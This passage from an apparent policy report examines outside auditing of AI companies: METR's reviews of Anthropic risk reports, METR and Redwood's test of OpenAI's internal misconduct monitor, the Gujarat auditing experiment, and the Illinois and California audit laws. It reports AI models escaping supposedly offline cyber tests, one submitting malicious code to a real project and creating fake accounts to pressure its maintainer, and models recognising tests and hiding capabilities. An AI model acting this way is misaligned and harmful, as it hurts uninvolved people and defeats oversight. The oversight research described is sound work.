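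In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time it mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were. These tests look for signs that a model would act against its developer's intentions, and a dangerous model can pass them if they are not sensitive enough. METR reviewed the February 11 version of the report, and Anthropic had sent it a revised version by March 3.

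The next review was harsher. In February, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, based partly on an internal survey about use of the model. In May, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR added that the argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably, and so add to the danger, before it could do all of the work.

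METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. It based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

The miscounted answer was a small mistake, but readers of the public report could hardly have found it. METR also drew on redacted passages and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from the previous review, according to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

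### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. In the 186-page report, which covered February to July, the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low," according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight." They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and noted that they did not have the much deeper access the company had announced five days earlier. Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the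 company and kept its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

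METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about what the company's models could do covertly, whether they were misaligned, and whether safeguards would prevent the harm if they were. Each claim can support the conclusion that the risk is low, but some will hold for longer than others.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model can carry out a catastrophic plan, a 20% chance that it will try if it can, and a 50% chance that the safeguards will fail if it tries. The overall risk is 0.1%. Now suppose the company trains a successor in the same way and keeps the same safeguards, but the chance that the new model can carry out the plan is 50%. The overall risk rises fiftyfold, to 5%, although the company's training and monitoring are no worse.

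If METR had been reassured mainly by Anthropic's safeguards, some of that reassurance might have carried over to the next model. Limited capabilities are a good reason to think a model is safe, but a company that keeps building more capable models will eventually be unable to rely on that reason. The reason also depends on measuring capabilities correctly. Anthropic listed among the limitations of its argument that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than it believed.

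In both this review and the one in May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but thought the company had not shown it to be true. A reader who learned only that METR had agreed with Anthropic would therefore miss the most useful part of each review.

### Eleven weeks on the pace of research

In its deepest published study of Anthropic, which ran from mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its researchers interviewed employees and had what they called "unprecedented access to internal data," according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

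METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and METR's team disagreed about some of it. But if it is even approximately right, the models' limited capabilities will not reassure METR for as long as earlier progress would have suggested.

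METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out alongside the study on November 5. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had as of July 15, but it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. This matters because a company that judges for itself whether it has crossed such a threshold may also be deciding whether it needs an outside review.

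The public cannot check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and that it removed the most important evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

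Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the redacted data was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, but it is also reasonable on safety grounds, because someone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should not want every developer to learn how the leader speeds up its research.

Still, because METR's evidence is secret, other researchers cannot easily tell why its finding differs from OpenAI's. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI soon released its own research with richer data and found only a small increase in the pace of progress on a similar measure. AI may be helping one company more than the other, or the two groups may have measured the effect differently.

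Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had already argued in September that the public needs to see the evidence about risk as well as the evaluators' judgment of it (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra 2026). Accountants broadly agree on what it means for a company's books to be in order, so they can tell the public that the books are in order without publishing every invoice. AI evaluators don't yet agree on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an expert verdict based on secret evidence deserves less trust than it would in accounting.

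In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. It would rather show the information to evaluators and let them publish their reasoning and conclusions. That is clearly better than showing it to nobody, but it works less well when the company redacts the evidence that the conclusions depend on.

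### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI uses an automated system to watch for misconduct by the AI agents working inside the company. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test it. The researchers started on July 21, the day OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, and finished on August 11.

The METR and Redwood researchers could see OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and that they used company devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October.

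OpenAI was already expanding the system while the researchers were testing it. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company wrote that it now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the researchers' findings helped it strengthen the safeguards during the expansion, but it is hard to know how much of the expanded monitoring to credit to them.

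OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Much of that secrecy is justified, since a detailed list of weaknesses could help an agent or an attacker exploit them. But OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently reveal whether it had done so. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the summary leaves out something important that would have been safe to publish. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

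The missing verification seems easier to fix. If two people could find the flaws in three weeks, they could probably check the repairs in less time.

### An incident Anthropic had missed

Sometimes a company finds a problem because it has to prepare material for an outsider. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins by its models. The company thought it had searched every test in which a model could have reached the internet.

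Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

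Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

METR did not find the fourth incident, and Anthropic might have discovered it eventually without METR. But the company had already searched once and announced the results, so it had little reason to look again until it needed a complete set of records for someone else.

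According to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), in October Anthropic described further, milder misconduct by its models on real websites, including the false tip to the police, and said it was restricting internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its controls worked.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that it had also overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, and it led the company to raise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, ai.rud.is reported.

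### The British government's test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

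The institute published a first report on August 4 and a fuller one, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October. For the second, its researchers replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved this way. The model attacked no less often when they told it that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. But when they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so it did not simply misunderstand the situation. Anthropic, which published its own investigation the same day, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

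This was probably more informative than asking the model questions about hacking, because it showed what the model would do during a long task with real tools. The institute also published results that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself. The results do not show how often the model would behave like this with its normal safeguards on. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing the test.

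The institute has since stopped leaving internet access on by default. Outside testers also handle dangerous systems and can make the same kinds of mistakes as the companies they check.

### Access on the companies' terms

The terms of these assessments varied a great deal, even for the same assessor at the same company.

| Assessment | What the assessors could see | The company's control over publication |
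|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | The internal version of the Risk Report | Could block or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, eleven weeks | Internal data and interviews with staff | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on it |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff | Agreed to a broad public summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the assessors could not independently disclose that |
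| METR's continuing work at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | No power to block reports; can remove only narrow categories of information, and METR can publicly object |

The last row shows a clear improvement. Six METR researchers have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models work, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

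Only METR has these terms so far. Assessors in Anthropic's middle tier see less but can publish without the company's approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. There may be good reasons to give a specialist less access, but requiring permission to publish unfavorable findings seems harder to justify.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different, weaker commitment it had made at the White House.

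Some companies have given outside assessors much less access than these two. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot on the danger of AI agents escaping control inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI, the other company the San Francisco Public Press listed as covered by SB 53, did not.

Comparing companies by how many faults outsiders have found is risky, because Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors in and so look worse than if they had kept everyone out. If customers, investors or prosecutors treat every published flaw as a reason to punish the company, other companies will learn not to invite assessors in.

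The companies also have a large say in which risks outsiders investigate and what they can publish, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out. Critics have asked how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it has kept some independence, but outsiders can't know what it might have written under different terms.

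SB 53 would not prevent Anthropic from ending METR's access. Even if the company had promised that access in the safety plan the law requires, it could rewrite the plan.

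## Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with them. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous, a member of METR's technical staff, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. An auditor that depended on the companies' fees would also risk losing income.

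### How an honest auditor becomes lenient

When a company hires and pays its own auditor and decides whether to rehire it the next year, the auditor has a conflict of interest because it gains by being lenient.

When developers choose their own auditors, the published reports can skew in their favor even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three honest firms compete to audit Alder, whose plan promises 20 working days of outside testing. The testers had the model for 20 days but lost two of them to a fault in Alder's software. The strictest firm would report a breach, the second would mention the lost days but call them minor, and the third would count them as testing days. Each position is defensible, but Alder has an obvious reason to hire the third firm. If other companies choose the same way, the strictest firm will run out of clients and the public will read mostly favorable reports.

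Dependence on access has a similar effect. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had shaped its pilot study of four AI companies. It let any company withdraw without public notice, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR stood by its findings, and each choice seems reasonable by itself, but readers might have learned more from an assessor that did not need the companies' goodwill. State legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

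METR relies mainly on donations and refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts extensive free use of the companies' models. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). Commercial auditors depend more on the companies they check for money. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to test its safeguards, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (CNBC, 2026).

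### The experiment in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on whether different arrangements help comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the state pollution board.

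Under the rules, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

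Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of the plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
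- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover careful work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

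The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For soot and dust, auditors reported that 93% of plants complied, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over the limit. The auditors put 73% of their soot and dust readings just below the limit, which satisfied the client without looking suspiciously good. The colleges found only 19% of readings in that range.

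The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the old system's problem was its incentives, not a lack of competent auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system. 39% of auditors' soot and dust readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

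About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they had the most to fear. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

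Duflo and colleagues introduced all the reforms at once, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomized its timing. They also warned that the effects might fade if the colleges began colluding with the auditors, and that the results might not apply to other industries.

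Under the old system, auditors already faced a limit on consecutive years and could lose their certificates. These rules did not keep the auditors honest, which is a bad sign for any AI law that relies mainly on rotation and licensing.

### What carries over to AI

A central fund could pay AI auditors as easily as one paid pollution auditors. Assigning auditors to companies could work too, but each assignment would have to last longer than a year, because an auditor may need months to understand how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues made the same point about accountants, who need time to learn a client's books.

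The colleges' second readings are harder to copy in AI audits. Anyone with the right instrument can measure the smoke from the same chimney. Similarly, a second AI auditor could count the testing days in Alder's logs, interview the same staff, or repeat a test on a saved copy of the model. These checks would cover most of a compliance audit, but no instrument measures the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. If one team rates that risk as low and another as moderate, neither was necessarily careless, and a bonus for agreement might only encourage auditors to guess what their colleagues will say.

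Waiting to see whose risk estimate was better doesn't help much either, because even ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence. A company with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one, and a company with a tenth of that yearly risk would have about a 99% chance.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical idea that might suit AI better, which is to change something at random and see whether the inspector reports it. The state could arrange for Alder to secretly weaken a filter in the auditors' copy of a model, or remove a week of test records, and then check whether the auditors notice. This would measure their diligence against a known answer, but only for faults that someone had thought to plant.

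The penalties that gave Gujarat's dirtiest plants good reason to fear an honest report may have no equivalent under SB 53. A company that learns from an honest auditor that its safety plan is too weak can leave the plan unchanged, as long as it follows it and doesn't mislead the public about the risk.

### Credit ratings, where the product is a judgment

Credit ratings resemble AI audits more closely than pollution readings do, because a rating is a judgment about something that may never happen. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of what goes wrong when the party seeking a rating pays for it. In the first, Griffin and Tang studied a single agency that rated packages of loans. The staff who monitored existing ratings judged the packages more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

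In the other study, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated companies had more business at stake. This is roughly what one would expect if money influences close calls. AI auditors will probably face more close calls than rating agencies do, because they have less data.

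### Insurers or competing verifiers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, would give the job of checking AI companies to insurers. His essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) criticizes proposals for independent verification organizations, private bodies that would compete for AI companies' business under a government license. The approach grew out of a theory in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Supporters of these proposals expect competition to improve the checking, but Weil expects companies to shop for the most lenient verifier, especially if passing protects them from lawsuits.

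The government could revoke a lenient verifier's license. But Weil points out that the government would need a lot of expertise to recognize leniency, and its lack of expertise is the main reason for using private verifiers.

He would require AI companies to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would have a reason to judge the risk accurately, because they have to pay the claims if they underestimate it and lose customers if they overestimate it. They could hire the same experts a verifier would, and the government would only have to set a minimum amount of coverage and make sure insurers could pay.

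Supporters of private verifiers often point to Underwriters Laboratories, since manufacturers pay for its tests and people still trust its mark. Weil replies that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. He argues that its present arrangement works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they want serious tests. An AI agent, however, can harm a company that has never dealt with its developer.

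Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the verifier model, accepts that verifiers who depend on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff," CNBC reported. His answer is government oversight. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are separate bodies. This would stop a verifier from lowering the written standard to please a client, but the verifier could still apply the standard leniently.

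Freedman and Hadfield also argue that insurers need verifiers first, because they have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk. Insurers have been pulling back from AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. It recommends licensing verifiers and collecting the missing data on losses. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of accidents, and that they can charge more when a risk is hard to judge.

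The two ideas are more compatible than they seem in this dispute. An insurer would probably hire the same small group of evaluators, but the evaluators would then work for a client that loses money if they are wrong.

Insurance works worst for the largest disasters. Suppose an insurer has $2 billion at stake, and there is a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $2 million, because it can't lose more than its $2 billion. Weil concedes that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would add public oversight, make insurers disclose their assessments, and perhaps charge every frontier developer a share of the damage from any catastrophe that one of them causes. He also argues that better containment of AI agents and other precautions against ordinary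 losses would reduce the extreme risks too. That seems likely for hacking, but less likely for biological weapons, where a company might have no small losses to learn from.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by the state | A company could not shop for a lenient auditor | Officials would have to know which auditors are competent |
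| Pooled fees | No single company could cut off an auditor's income | Companies that ran the fund together might prefer undemanding audits |
| Rotation | A new auditor might expose what the last one overlooked | There are few auditors, and each needs time to learn the company |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors would have less reason to please a past or future employer | They shrink a small pool of experts |
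| Re-checks | A lenient auditor would risk exposure | They work better for facts than for judgments |
| Auditor liability | A careless approval would cost the auditor money | Small auditors could not pay for a catastrophe |

Several of these remedies are weak on their own. If a fund pays the auditors but companies still choose them, auditors can still win business by being lenient. Auditors assigned by the state can collect their fee and do little work if the state never re-checks it. Combining assignment, pooled pay and re-checks comes closest to what worked in Gujarat.

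Newsom's expert panel suggested in November that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, CalMatters reported. One of the panel's four members, Gillian Hadfield, helped develop the theory of regulatory markets, so at least one leading supporter of private verifiers seems open to letting someone other than the company choose them.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes in detail how companies could pool money for audits. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would both choose and pay the assessors. If the cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues are roughly right, even the smallest of these contributions could pay for a high-assurance audit.

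METR doesn't charge fees, so pooling them would not relieve the pressure on it. METR needs access that a company cannot withdraw, and an auditor assigned by the state would have such access only if the law also required the company to provide it.

Reforms usually leave companies to hire and pay their own auditors, as they still do in financial auditing. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. In 2002, Congress responded by creating a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricting the other services those auditors could sell to clients. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it did not.

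Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. A letter signed by more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators proposes a less formal way to check auditors' work. According to Jefferson Public Radio, it asks companies to give several evaluation groups as much access as the companies' own safety staff, and to let each group fully control what it publishes. If one group softened its findings, another that had seen the same evidence could contradict it.

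**Auditor liability.** The audit clause that legislators deleted from SB 53 would have fined auditors up to $10,000 for breaking the rules, which would have done little to deter a large firm. Much larger fines could drive out nonprofits. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is a large sum for a nonprofit, but only about 7% of the $1 billion in damage that would count as a catastrophe under SB 53. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, suggests requiring auditors to carry insurance against professional mistakes once insurers offer suitable policies.

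### The shortage of outside experts

All of these remedies need auditors, and there are few. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that the companies' safety arguments are becoming more complex, so METR has to compete with them for the same people.

Freedman and Hadfield agree that most of the expertise is inside the companies, but they do not think talent is lacking, because research groups, cybersecurity firms and big audit firms already have much of what verification requires. The expertise an auditor needs depends on the type of audit. An accountant who has never worked at an AI company can check whether Alder tested for 20 days and who approved the release. Judging whether a test would expose a model that hides its abilities probably takes someone who has trained such models, and many of those people have worked for a frontier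 developer.

Barring all former employees from audits would leave the hardest judgments to people who understand the models less well, so it seems better to bar them only from auditing their own work, and only for a time. California's AB 1405 will prohibit auditors from assigning anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the company for the subject of the audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, because an auditor who hopes to join Alder next year also has a reason to judge it leniently.

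Auditors who used to work at an AI company may still own its shares after a waiting period because, as Koivula and Tlaie note, people who leave these companies usually cannot sell their shares for some time. A former Anthropic researcher who still held Anthropic shares would have a financial reason to be lenient with Anthropic and perhaps harsh on OpenAI.

Donations raise similar questions. Unlike METR, AVERI says it has taken money from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Brundage told Fortune that these donors "would love to see more accountability." That is plausible, but a donor with shares in one company might especially want its competitors held accountable.

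## Audit laws in Illinois and California

In 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers, and California became the first to regulate who may perform AI audits. From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year, but it will not license the auditors. California will register auditors and offer some of them an official credential, but no company has to hire one. In both states, companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

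### How the Illinois audit works

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies most of SB 53, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue, its definition of a catastrophic risk and its ten topics for a safety plan. For a company that already complies with California's law, the main changes are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations, a yearly filing and the audit.

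Law firms disagree about when these duties start. Cooley says the whole law takes effect on January 1, 2028, while Wilson Sonsini says most of it takes effect a year earlier. The statute supports Wilson Sonsini's reading because it applies the 2028 date only to the safety plan and the audit. LegiScan also lists the act as effective from January 1, 2027.

| Start | Duties |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protections, the ban on false statements, and a yearly statement of who owns and runs the company |
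| January 1, 2028 | The safety plan and the yearly audit |

In 2027 a large developer must summarize the risk assessments it made under its safety plan, although Illinois does not yet require it to have such a plan. This should cause little trouble, because the companies already have plans under SB 53.

A company that passes the thresholds after 2027 has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

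The audit required by the Illinois statute covers only Section 10, which contains the rules on safety plans, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as a check of compliance with the whole act. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in Section 15, so an auditor would check whether a company followed its safety plan in responding to an incident, but would not have to check whether it told the state. This is a strange omission, given how much of the trouble in 2026 involved incidents that companies had disclosed late or failed to notice.

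The auditor must have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." No state agency checks this in advance. If a company hired an unqualified firm, the attorney general would have to notice and go to court.

Illinois law bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a company can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. The law sets no waiting period for auditors who used to work at the company. The ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm, so an individual auditor who owns shares in the company could apparently take part. For the firm's staff, the law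 requires only that the report disclose any conflicts of interest.

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. To protect its secrets or public safety, the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes and copies. These limits seem sensible for a document about nerve agents, but an auditor who could never take notes would have trouble comparing a long safety plan with months of test records.

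The law does not mention interviews with staff or access to the models. A competent auditor would presumably ask for interviews anyway, since the report must cover whether the responsible senior staff have real authority. But the company could refuse and point out that the law requires only "materials."

### What the auditor reports, and to whom

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the company has substantially complied with Section 10;
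- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for complying better;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible;
- the methods of the audit and the kinds of information the auditor examined;
- the names of the people involved, their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a short summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The company makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds that SB 53 allows for safety plans, and must explain them as far as it safely can. If state officials ask to see the report, the company may give them a redacted version too.

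So only the company and its auditor are sure to see the full report. The attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation. The legislators seem to have expected that the state might obtain full reports, because they exempted any unredacted reports it holds from public-records requests.

This is still much more open than the audit clause that California's legislators removed from SB 53, which would have given the public nothing.

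A company that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A bad report is not itself a violation, and the company does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. But breaking its own safety plan is a violation, and the report may help the attorney general find such violations, which is most of its value to the public. Cooley warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators."

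The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly, whereas the deleted California clause would have allowed a small fine.

### Mostly a compliance audit

Suppose an Illinois auditor examines two imaginary companies, Alder, which has a precise plan, and Birch, which has a vague one. Alder promised 20 working days of outside testing and allowed 18. The auditor must report the shortfall if it is material, along with Alder's explanation, but could still conclude that Alder had "substantially" complied. Birch promised to test "as appropriate" and had its own staff test for a week, so the auditor would probably find nothing to report.

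The Illinois audit is therefore mainly a compliance audit. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) likewise describes it as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. Illinois also left out a useful part of the deleted California clause, which would have required the auditor to identify any part of a plan too unclear to check. That would have been the most valuable finding an auditor could make about Birch. Without this requirement, the audit gives companies another reason to write vague plans.

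Two parts of the law could lead an auditor to find weaknesses other than broken promises. One is the assessment of internal controls, which might show, for example, that Birch's head of safety has no power to delay a release.

The ban on false statements is also in Section 10, so the auditor has to consider what the company has said about catastrophic risk. If Birch tells customers that its model could not help anyone build a weapon, the auditor would need to look at the test results to know whether that claim was misleading. Doing so comes close to judging whether Birch's safeguards are adequate. However, the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a cautious company could avoid the problem by saying little. Auditors may also interpret this part of their job narrowly.

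### Whether there will be auditors by 2028

NetChoice, a tech trade association, opposed SB 315 because the law requires generally accepted standards and auditors with proven competence, and NetChoice thinks neither will exist in time. It called the audit requirement an "impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline." Latham & Watkins raised a milder form of this concern, noting that accounting firms may not know enough about AI safety and that AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

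The objection is weaker against a compliance audit than it would be against an adequacy audit. Accountants already have professional standards for checking whether a client followed its stated procedures, and the law lets an audit firm rely on outside safety experts. There are also few clients. If the number is still close to the five companies that the San Francisco Public Press listed in 2025, Illinois needs only a handful of competent teams.

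A company could also avoid the Illinois audit by declaring that it will follow a federal rule instead. The state would first have to find that the federal rule was substantially equivalent to its own law, including the requirement for independent audits.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

California's credential for auditors comes from a more ambitious idea, Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets." The government would decide what safety outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for their business.

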